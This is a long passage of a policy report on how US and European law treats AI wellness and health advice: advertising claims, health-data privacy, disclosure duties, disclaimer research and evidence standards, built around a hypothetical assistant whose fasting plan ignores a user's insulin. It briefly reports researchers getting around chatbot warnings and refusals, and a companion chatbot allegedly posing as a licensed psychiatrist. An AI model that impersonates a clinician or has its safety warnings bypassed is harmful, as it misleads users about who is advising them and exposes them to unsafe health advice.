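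Texas sued OpenAI later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. At least eleven states are now suing OpenAI. No court has decided whether any of the states' claims is right. Wellness advice is a small part of these claims, but a settlement could still change that advice. Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on its platforms after similar suits. Florida has already asked its court to keep ChatGPT from minors and to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

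In an earlier and narrower case, the Texas attorney general settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to disclose the known risks of its products. A numerical claim is much easier to test than a claim to be trustworthy, so cautious companies have a reason to prefer the vaguer claim.

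European consumer law leaves a similar gap. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik note that it covers misleading claims, omissions and manipulative design but mainly protects consumers' economic interests. It does not require a provider to correct users' mistaken medical assumptions or to show before launch that its answers are clinically valid.

### The fasting plan as a health claim

In the healthy version, the company's advertising matters more than the plan. If the company advertises that its plans help people lose weight, it needs trials of those plans, and studies showing that fasting can work would probably not be enough. Unless the company earns money from the supplement's sale, the recommendation counts as its claim only if AI outputs do, which is contested.

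The user's remark about type 2 diabetes does not create a claim either, because it is not evidence of what the company has told consumers. But reasonable viewers would take an advertisement showing someone smiling at a glucose monitor as a promise about diabetes, and the FTC would expect the company to have evidence from people with the disease.

The FTC has its strongest case when the user takes insulin. A company that advertises advice based on a user's medical records invites people to assume that the assistant takes their medicines into account. If the assistant ignores the medication list, that assumption is false, and the error matters to anyone who takes insulin. A disclaimer that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment does not correct the assumption, because users still cannot tell which records the assistant consulted.

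The company might also have to disclose the danger even if it never advertised its plans as safe. FTC staff say, for example, that the marketer of a herbal sleep aid should disclose that it interferes with common prescription drugs for anxiety and depression, even though the product is harmless by itself. The interaction between fasting and insulin is closely comparable, so FTC law gives the company a reason to publish the plain warning that a lawyer reading the FDA's wellness guidance might want to soften.

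Unfairness is a plausible second theory. Dangerously low blood sugar is a substantial injury, the user cannot see that the assistant has overlooked the insulin, and having the assistant ask about insulin would cost the company almost nothing. But the FTC acts against practices, and one bad answer may be an accident. The agency would have to show that the assistant regularly overlooks medication lists. Its evidence would probably come from the company's logs and test results, which it can demand in an investigation.

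## Health data: what privacy law covers when users connect records and wearables

The assistant that wrote the fasting plan could read the user's medical records only because the user had sent it a copy. In the United States, sending that copy changes which privacy law applies. For example, suppose a hospital in Washington State gives a patient who takes insulin an HbA1c test, which estimates average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The patient then connects the hospital account to an AI assistant.

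| Where the result is | Main US privacy law |
|---|---|
| The hospital's records | HIPAA |
| An intermediary that passes it to the assistant | The FTC Act, or HIPAA if the intermediary works for the hospital |
| The AI company's servers | The FTC Act, the Health Breach Notification Rule and state health-data laws |
| An advertiser, or a buyer of the company | The same laws, plus bankruptcy law if the company has failed |

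### Why HIPAA stops at the app

HIPAA covers a patient's test result while the hospital or a business associate (a firm that handles data for the hospital) holds it. The hospital may use the result for treatment and billing but generally needs the patient's written authorisation before giving it to an advertiser.

HIPAA also gives patients the right to have their electronic records sent to an app of their choice. According to guidance from HHS, the federal health department, a hospital generally cannot refuse because it distrusts the app, even if the app will share the records or store them unencrypted. Once the app has the records, HIPAA no longer protects that copy unless the app's developer is working for the hospital. HIPAA still protects the hospital's own copy, and the hospital is not liable for what an independent app does with the records it receives.

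The rule against hospitals vetoing apps makes sense because some would otherwise cite privacy to stop patients from taking their records elsewhere. But it leaves patients to judge an app's data practices for themselves.

Whether HIPAA applies to an AI company can depend on which of its products receives the data. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* explains that the consumer feature comes without the contract that HIPAA requires of business associates. OpenAI sells hospitals and clinicians separate versions of ChatGPT that support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA can apply to OpenAI when a doctor enters a lab result into one of those versions, but it does not apply when the patient connects the same result to the consumer version.

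Health records usually pass through another company between the hospital and the assistant. *The health AI agent rush*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counts five companies that launched health AI products between January and March 2026, all of which connect to records through intermediaries. OpenAI uses b.well, which CyberScoop reported promises not to sell personal data and voluntarily follows an industry code of conduct. The FTC could treat breaking such a promise as deception, but a company can leave a voluntary code.

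Data from the patient's own watch usually start outside HIPAA, because no hospital or insurer collected them.

### What the FTC's breach rule adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) requires companies that offer personal health records outside HIPAA to notify the people affected by a breach, the FTC and sometimes the media. The current version took effect on 29 July 2024.

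The 2024 amendments to the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule brought most wellness apps under the rule. According to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, the rule now expressly covers fitness, sleep and diet services, and a personal health record need only have "the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources". An assistant that connects to both hospital records and a watch very probably meets that definition.

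Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) explains that almost any disclosure of identifiable health data without the consumer's authorisation counts as a breach under the rule, including disclosure to an advertising platform, so a breach need not involve a hacker. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) adds that the rule covers health information that a company infers from other data, and gives the maximum penalty at the time as $51,744 per violation.

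The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. The agency alleged that GoodRx promised not to share health information with advertisers, then gave it to Facebook, Google and others. In one instance, GoodRx allegedly uploaded the contact details of customers who had bought particular medicines, such as blood-pressure drugs, so that Facebook could find their profiles and show them health advertisements. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing but paid a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

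If an AI company passed the HbA1c result to an advertiser without permission, the GoodRx case would be a close precedent. But the rule covers disclosure to outsiders, so it probably does not apply to a company that uses the result to train its own model, and it does not apply if the user authorised the disclosure. The FTC's withdrawal of its policy on health-app breaches did not repeal the rule, since repeal would normally take a formal rulemaking, but it suggests the agency is less interested in enforcing the rule broadly.

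### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The strongest state law, the Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), responds to a gap in HIPAA. Lawmakers found that residents expect HIPAA to protect their health data, although it does not cover many apps and websites. The Act exempts data that HIPAA protects, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted, so it covers the AI company's copy of a lab result but not the hospital's.

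The Act defines consumer health data as personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. It covers vital signs, symptoms, prescriptions and health information that a company derives from non-health information, including by machine learning. If an assistant infers from someone's grocery lists that they probably have diabetes, that inference is consumer health data, and the Act treats making it as a form of collection.

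The consent rules depend on what the company wants to do:

- To collect health data, it needs consent for a specified purpose, unless the data are necessary for a service that the consumer requested.
- To share them with another company, it needs separate consent, with the same exception.
- To sell them, it needs a signed authorisation.
- To use them for a purpose it has not disclosed, it must disclose the purpose and get consent first.

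Consent has to be "freely given, specific, informed, opt-in, voluntary, and unambiguous". Accepting general terms of use is not enough.

People can also sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* explains that any violation of the Act also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce. IAPP's *Washington's My Health, My Data Act* identifies this right to sue as a reason the Act's broad definitions matter to businesses. The right is limited, however, because the Consumer Protection Act requires private plaintiffs to show an injury to their business or property. Someone who is merely distressed that a company trained a model on their lab results may not be able to sue.

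### Other states and Congress

Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue under it, and Connecticut has added consumer health data to its general privacy statute. California's medical-confidentiality law treats some businesses as health-care providers if they offer software designed to hold medical information for consumers. That could cover a health-records feature, though a company would argue that a general-purpose assistant isn't designed for that purpose. New York's legislature passed a health-data bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it.

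Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. The bill would direct HHS, in consultation with the FTC, to write privacy and security standards for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as data from apps and smartwatches. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Until Congress acts, the patient in Washington State has rights over the HbA1c result that patients in most other states lack.

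### Europe protects the data wherever they go

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data, such as a lab result, the same special status whether a hospital or an AI company holds it. A company may not process health data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer assistant the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before an organisation processes such data on a large scale. Data that only allows inferences about a person's health can also count. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data.

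Britain's privacy rules stayed largely the same after it left the EU. Australia's privacy regulator counts gyms and weight-loss clinics as health service providers, which must follow the Privacy Act however small they are.

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik doubt that consent is a sufficient safeguard, partly because health assistants affect people other than the user. If millions of people ask an assistant before they see a doctor, it can change how busy clinics are and whose advice people trust. Individual users cannot weigh those effects when they click "agree", and privacy policies do not give them the information to try. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik also point out that much of the data comes from public health systems, while private companies would gain most of the value.

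OpenAI invites users to add their family's medical history. A user who types that their mother has Huntington's disease, an inherited condition, discloses facts about her and possibly about the user's siblings, though only the user has consented.

One of their remedies, better consent, would help individual users but leave the collective effects unchanged. They want companies to ask for separate and specific consent before using health conversations for training, and to offer no discounts or extra services for agreeing. Their other proposals fit the argument better. These would limit commercial reuse whatever the user has agreed to, and use taxes or similar schemes to return some of the value to public health systems.

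### OpenAI's promises and what the law enforces

OpenAI's commitments about Health changed twice in 2026. After September, users could still read the stronger wording on training in an earlier version of the help page. The current wording is in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November.

| | January | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on synced records | No | No | No |
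| Training models on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |
| Targeting advertisements | No | No, for records and conversations that use them | No, for synced data; the promise no longer mentions conversations |
| Using the records in ordinary chats | No | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission |

*OpenAI's published commitments on Health data in 2026.*

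Separating records from conversations protects users less than it appears to. If the patient asks about the HbA1c result and the assistant repeats the number, it becomes part of the conversation. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI says the change will make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant, which is a real benefit, since conversations may show where its advice goes wrong. But the July promise protected users who relied on it without requiring them to change any setting.

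The July default of asking before each use has also loosened. Since September, new Health connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions." That option appears to let the assistant read the data without asking each time.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, anticipated such changes. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she warned that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and "can change the terms of its service at any time". She is right that no federal law sets a minimum standard for how a company may use such data internally, but she overstates how free OpenAI is to change its terms, particularly for data it already holds.

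The FTC has acted against companies that applied new terms to old data. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have a weak legal position if it trained on conversations from August without asking users again. For conversations after the change, clear notice may be enough.

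Washington's Act is stricter, because training is a new purpose and hard to describe as necessary for the advice the patient requested. A setting that is on by default does not look like opt-in consent. OpenAI could answer that users agreed when they connected their records, if the connection screens mentioned training. It could also answer that it removes identifying details first, since the Act does not cover properly de-identified data. In its notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" send users additional notice of material changes, whereas the Act would require their consent beforehand. No court has decided how the Act applies to model training.

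When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in a conversation stays until the user deletes the conversation. Washington residents can require a company to delete their health data from all its records, including backups, and to notify everyone it shared the data with. Whether a trained model counts as a record is untested, and removing one person's data from it would be technically difficult.

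A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, a federal judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted several months.

### When the company fails

Privacy promises are also at risk when a company goes bankrupt. Character.AI, the companion-chatbot service that Pennsylvania had sued over a fake psychiatrist, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its users' chats were among its assets. People tell companion chatbots about their moods, medicines and relationships, so many of those chats would count as consumer health data under Washington State law.

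Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026) states that user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of users under 18. Approval on those terms would therefore give the buyer adults' chats despite the states' objection.

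US bankruptcy law gives users some protection if a company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal information. A sale that breaks the policy then needs special court approval, and the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise it on consumers' privacy. But most policies allow such transfers. OpenAI's, for example, promises not to sell personal data but permits disclosure "in connection with a business transaction".

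Even Washington's Act doesn't treat a transfer of health data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale or sharing if the buyer complies with the Act, so the company doesn't need users' signed authorisation. The buyer must keep to the original purposes and honour deletion requests. In a state without such a law, users depend mainly on the old company's promises and on whether the court or the FTC holds the buyer to them.

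### Lawful data and unsafe advice

Suppose the hospital sends the HbA1c result securely, the patient gives explicit consent, and the AI company neither shares the data nor trains on them, all as the law intends. The assistant then reads the result, ignores the insulin on the medication list and recommends a 16-hour fast. The company has probably not violated any of the privacy laws described here. They are mainly meant to stop companies from using data in ways people have not agreed to, but this patient is in danger because the assistant did not use data it had permission to read.

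A plan that restricts when someone eats needs a check for insulin, and both the GDPR and Washington's Act allow a company to use data from the medication list for that purpose if the patient has consented. The GDPR also requires organisations to process no more data than they need, but that would be a poor reason to skip the check.

The GDPR's accuracy principle comes closest to addressing the quality of advice. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so it could help a patient whose medication list still shows a drug they stopped taking. But a recommendation such as "eat only between noon and 8 p.m." can be dangerous even when every fact behind it is correct.

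Consent may also make people trust the advice more. Martin and Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, observe that answers based on a user's own records seem like reasonably accurate applications of medical knowledge. The consent screen does not have to warn the patient that the assistant may overlook part of those records.

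## Disclosure: telling users what they are dealing with

A consent screen explains what a company may do with someone's records. It need not explain what kind of adviser will read them, or whether anyone has checked its advice. Lawmakers can require that through disclosure, meaning information a provider must give users about the system, its limits or its data use. A provider of wellness advice could have to disclose five separate things, and a law or proposal already exists for each:

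1. **The user is talking to a machine.** The EU's AI Act requires this of most systems that converse with people.
2. **No licensed professional is involved.** Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, propose a mandatory statement to this effect in every medically related answer.
3. **No regulator has reviewed the product.** US law requires a similar statement on supplement labels that make claims about the body.
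4. **How strong the evidence is.** The FDA requires wording about this on foods and supplements that carry "qualified" health claims, which rest on limited science.
5. **How the company uses personal data.** Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to disclose its purposes for health data.

Only the AI Act and Washington's Act bind a company whose AI assistant gives wellness advice. The label rules apply to makers of foods and supplements, and the statement about licensed professionals is only a proposal.

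### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The AI Act's disclosure duty applies whatever an assistant's purpose, so it covers wellness advice. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. No notice is needed if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would realise they are dealing with an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about fasting already knows this, so the duty adds little. It matters more for a coaching service that sends text messages under a human first name.

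The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), by contrast, requires disclosure of the AI even if any reasonable consumer would notice it. But the duty, in force since January 2026, falls only on government agencies and on providers of health care, which the Code defines as services from a licensed, registered or certified individual. It therefore does not cover a company that offers a wellness assistant directly to the public. A licensed dietitian who used the same assistant to write a client's fasting plan would probably have to tell the client, although that client would be better protected than someone who used the assistant directly. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem.

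### Laws against posing as a clinician

Several states have restricted what an AI system or its maker may claim to be. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) is the broadest. California had long prohibited people from using professional titles without a licence, but its rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The new law lets the state's licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a forbidden title "in the advertising or functionality". It also bans any term implying that a licensed human is providing the system's "care, advice, reports, or assessments", and each prohibited use is a separate violation.

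The word "functionality" in AB 489 probably extends the law to what an assistant tells users, as well as its maker's advertisements. "Advice" is also broad enough to include diet and exercise. But the law forbids only false impressions, so an assistant that calls itself an AI wellness coach complies without disclosing anything. Google's promise of a "medical expert" is a harder case, because a board could argue that it implies a licensed human.

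Oregon's law is much narrower. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) prohibits "a nonhuman entity" from using eight nursing titles, such as registered nurse and nurse practitioner, or their abbreviations. The list doesn't include "AI nurse". An earlier version of the bill covered "nurse" and similar titles, but legislators replaced that wording with the list. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes the law as covering the title of nurse, which fits the earlier version better.

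Under Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, a developer or deployer may not advertise or represent that an AI system is a qualified mental health professional or can act as one (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). A company could therefore break the law by promising that its assistant does a therapist's job, even if it never calls the assistant a therapist. Consumers can sue, and the civil penalty is $5,000 per violation. The statute restricts how companies present their systems and leaves them free to offer stress advice, although Ruder lists Tennessee among the states that ban AI therapy chatbots. A rival bill would have made it a serious felony to train AI to act as a licensed mental health professional.

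| Law | Main rule | Effect on a wellness assistant that does not pose as a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Covered, though the exception will often apply |
| Texas AI act | Government agencies and health-care providers must disclose AI | Not covered |
| California AB 489 | No terms implying a licence or a licensed human | Nothing to disclose |
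| Oregon HB 2748 | No use of eight nursing titles | Nothing to disclose |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | No presenting AI as a mental health professional | Nothing to disclose |

A similar bill in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would bar AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. But Athni notes that in late 2025 the federal executive directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considers too obstructive. Meanwhile, Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that each state is setting its own terms for chatbot disclosures.

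### Customised chatbots with professional titles

OpenAI lets users build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and publish them in a store. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, searched the store over five days in September 2024 and found 1,055 GPTs that offered health information or assistance, 927 of them at least partly for patients. In 624 cases the name or description included a professional title, most often therapist, psychologist or doctor. They found none of the 1,055 in the American, European or Australian device listings they searched.

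Most of these GPTs had few users. Ten of them accounted for over 80% of roughly 360,000 conversations, and one, named "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for about 55%. Its name claims two professions but says the therapy is not medical. The researchers also questioned the ten most popular GPTs. Two gave no information about themselves, and none of the other eight could cite specific research showing that it was safe.

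The 59% share with professional titles is weak evidence of how common such titles are, because the search terms included "doctor", "nurse", "therapist" and "psychologist". The researchers also did not search for diet or fitness, and they classified the GPTs by their names and descriptions without testing the advice. The study does show how easily anyone could publish a chatbot with a clinician's title. One was called "Registered Nurse", a name that Oregon and California now forbid. Such names raise a similar question to Pennsylvania's case over Emilie, the character that claimed to be a psychiatrist: whether the user who built the chatbot or the company that hosts it should be responsible.

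Laws about titles are based on the assumption that a title makes people trust the advice more. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people trusted an "AI nurse" no more than a general-purpose chatbot. This is some reason to worry less about labels that openly include the word AI. The result does not apply to Emilie, which allegedly supplied a licence number.

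### Europe's label for wellness apps

The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing electronic health records across member states, creates a label for wellness apps. It defines a wellness app as software that its maker intends for processing health data, either to inform people about their health or to support care outside the health-care system. A dedicated health feature fits that definition better than a general-purpose assistant does.

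The label is compulsory only for apps whose makers claim that the apps work with electronic health record systems. Makers issue their own labels, which list the categories of health data for which the app meets the EU's technical requirements, the specifications it follows, and how long the label is valid (at most three years). National authorities check compliance, and the European Commission will run a public register of labelled apps. The rules apply from March 2029 to patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 to laboratory results, medical images and hospital discharge reports.

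None of this concerns the quality of the advice. By 2029 the assistant that wrote the fasting plan could carry a label confirming that it exchanges patient summaries, which include current medicines, in the correct format, and still ignore the user's insulin when giving advice. The label would be accurate, but a user could easily take it as an official endorsement of the app. An app that claims no connection to health records needs no label, even if the diets it recommends are dangerous.

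### How often chatbots add a disclaimer

Companies can also disclose limits voluntarily, and chatbots used to do so more often. Sharma and colleagues put 500 medical questions, based on common patient searches, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included no disclaimers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest, at 2.5%, in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category closest to fasting on insulin.

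The 2022 baseline is shaky because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also used the programmers' interface (API), so they did not count any permanent notice that a consumer app shows below the chat. More importantly, they did not count advice to see a doctor.

AI models still very often advise users to consult a professional. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested four models on 227 real patient queries in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. More urgent cases drew stronger advice. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which covers 41 models and mental-health questions, 85% of answers recommended a professional, while 11% contained a not-a-doctor disclaimer. The disclaimer rate ranged from under 2% in 21 of the models to 91% in Qwen 3.5 Plus.

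So models now rarely describe their own limits but still send people to a doctor. The referral is arguably more useful than a statement of limits because it tells people what to do next, but it loses value if it appears in nearly every answer. Reis's raters judged online advice sufficient as a first step for 77 of the 227 queries, yet GPT-4o explicitly told most of those patients to see a professional. None of these studies focused on diet or exercise, so they do not show how often wellness advice comes with either kind of caution.

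### Whether warnings change what people do

The common generic warning seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which adding the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far people followed diagnostic advice. Other interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not weaken the effect of a particular false statement. Features that made answers easier to check had more reliable effects. Explanations, however, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers.

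*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 200 older adults in China. It is especially relevant because one of its two scenarios was about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. All participants saw screenshots of a chatbot's answers. Half also saw source labels and a short note that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, with advice to check it. This group's stated intention to check was slightly higher (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but their intention to rely on the advice did not differ significantly. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and led to no actual source. That was sensible for an experiment on interfaces, but such labels would mislead users of a real product.

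A weaker study also gives disclaimers little support. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers were only sometimes associated with a greater willingness to get a second opinion. The study did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so it cannot isolate their effect. Its results do suggest that people may need help judging such advice, since 36% agreed that one wrong answer, about a headache with disturbed vision, was accurate.

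Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found no significant effect of a disclaimer's position among 52 respondents. The measure looks unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one. Some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. One participant in an interview-based study, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), reacted similarly, thinking that "real companies always have a disclaimer", but most participants said the disclaimer reminded them not to follow the advice automatically.

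These studies measured intentions or reactions to hypothetical advice, so they cannot show whether a warning prevents injuries. They also cannot show how a warning affects users who have seen it many times and have probably stopped reading it.

### Thirty years of supplement disclaimers

More than three decades after Congress made a disclaimer compulsory on some supplement labels, many consumers still wrongly assume that supplements are approved for safety and effectiveness before sale, according to *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice*. The review also cites a count in which products with the disclaimer made an average of 7.4 claims, compared with 5.5 for products without it. Because the law requires the disclaimer only on labels that make certain kinds of claim, this difference doesn't show that the disclaimer encourages claims.

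*Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* reports that most US consumers misread wording about the strength of evidence as a grade for the product's quality, when it describes how well science supports the claim. Users could similarly misread a notice that an AI diet coach has "limited evidence" as a grade for the coach's quality.

Neither result tests whether people understand the supplement disclaimer when they read it. The text beside it may make it harder to understand. Phrases such as "heart health" are ambiguous, as *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* points out, and may suggest protection against disease, which the disclaimer then contradicts in smaller print. An AI assistant that interprets someone's cholesterol results above the words "for general wellness" creates the same contradiction.

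### Whom a disclaimer protects

Critics argue that disclaimers mainly protect the company. A disclaimer helps to keep a product outside device law and gives the company something to cite if an injured user sues. Because the company gets these benefits whether or not anyone reads the disclaimer, it has little reason to make it prominent. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported for the Guardian that Google plays down warnings that the AI-generated medical advice above its search results may be wrong. Athni describes companies that market an "AI doctor" while denying that they practise medicine, as the prescription-renewal service Doctronic does.

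The disclaimers that chatbots write themselves can be just as unhelpful. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies. Warnings and refusals seemed to depend more on changes to the software than on the health complaint, and the researchers often got around them. The study concludes that such warnings may be necessary to protect companies but are unlikely to improve anyone's health when used inconsistently.

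The argument for disclosure is that it is cheap, quick and legally safer than controlling the advice. Yu and colleagues chose interface changes that need no retraining of the model. Tennessee's law took effect three months after the governor signed it. US courts are also more willing to accept a duty to state plain facts about a commercial service than a ban on giving an opinion. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

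Disclosure rules are legally safer, but courts can still strike them down. In 2018, in the case that rejected a separate category of "professional speech", the Supreme Court also ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres announce that they had no licence. The majority thought the state had shown only a hypothetical problem, and objected that the law could force a centre to print a long notice in many languages in its advertisements. A rule requiring every wellness assistant to announce that no clinician is involved looks similar. A state would need evidence that users are mistaken about this, and should keep the notice short.

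The cost argument is sound, but it does not address the critics' main point. A standard disclaimer is the same on a safe plan and a dangerous one, so it cannot help users tell them apart. Disclosure is more useful when it varies with the answer, for instance by listing the records the assistant used. That costs more, because the company has to track the sources its software uses.

### A notice for the fasting plan

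A notice covering all five points could still be short:

> You are talking to an AI system. No doctor or dietitian has checked this plan, and no regulator has reviewed this product. We have not tested whether its fasting plans are safe or effective. This plan uses your step counts, sleep times and lab results, but does not take your medicines into account.

In the healthy version, the notice does no harm and may discourage the user from expecting too much. In the diabetes version, the notice does not mention the disease the user has already described in the chat, and the user may assume the assistant took it into account. If a daughter copies the plan into a message to her father, he also won't see the notice.

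The notice matters most in the insulin version, but only its last sentence is useful, and only if the user already knows that fasting on an unchanged dose of insulin is dangerous. Someone who knew that would probably not have needed the notice. A direct warning about insulin and low blood sugar would protect a user on insulin better, because the notice mostly describes the company and its product rather than the danger.

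By printing the last sentence, the company would also admit the defect that an injured user would have to prove, so a lawyer might advise leaving it out. To print it truthfully, the company must know that its software ignored the medication list, and if it knows that, it could have the assistant ask users whether they take insulin.

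## Evidence standards: what proof could be required

A law could require a company to test its fasting plans instead of requiring it to admit that they are untested. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the tests should show that the assistant's answers are accurate, that people make good decisions after reading them, or that people who follow the advice end up healthier.

### Three kinds of proof

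| What the company proves | Example test for the fasting plan | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are accurate and safe | Simulate 300 people who want to lose weight, some with insulin, pregnancy or kidney disease in their records, and have independent dietitians mark the plans | What real people tell the assistant, and what they do with the plan |
| People act well on the answers | Randomly assign volunteers to the assistant or their usual sources, give each a character to play, some of them on insulin, and ask what they would do next | Whether they would do the same in their own lives, week after week |
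| Health improves | Randomly assign adults who want to lose weight to the assistant or a printed diet guide, and compare their weight and any injuries after a year | Rare harms, and how well a later version works |

An accuracy test is the cheapest form of evidence, and a company can rerun it overnight, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. If the assistant handles all 300 simulated users safely, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails once in a hundred times has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

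A model can give good answers without leading its users to good decisions. In the Oxford-led study, the models named a relevant condition far more often on their own than people did when using them. Even good decisions may not improve health, since someone can understand a diet and still give it up after three weeks.

A law could set different standards for safety and benefit. The first two tests could show that a plan is unlikely to put anyone in hospital, which may be enough for a company that claims no health benefit. Only a trial can show that the plan works, and the FTC already expects trials from companies that advertise a health benefit. A company would still need the accuracy test before a trial, because it would be unethical to let volunteers on insulin follow unchecked fasting plans for a year.

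### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA sketched a way to test generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The paper includes 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to use the methods described.

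Regulators usually check software by testing a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

The FDA's first idea is to place each function on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis shows whether the function gives information, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The vertical axis shows how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, reproduces several examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, or on whether to go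 to hospital with chest pain, ranks high even though it is only information.

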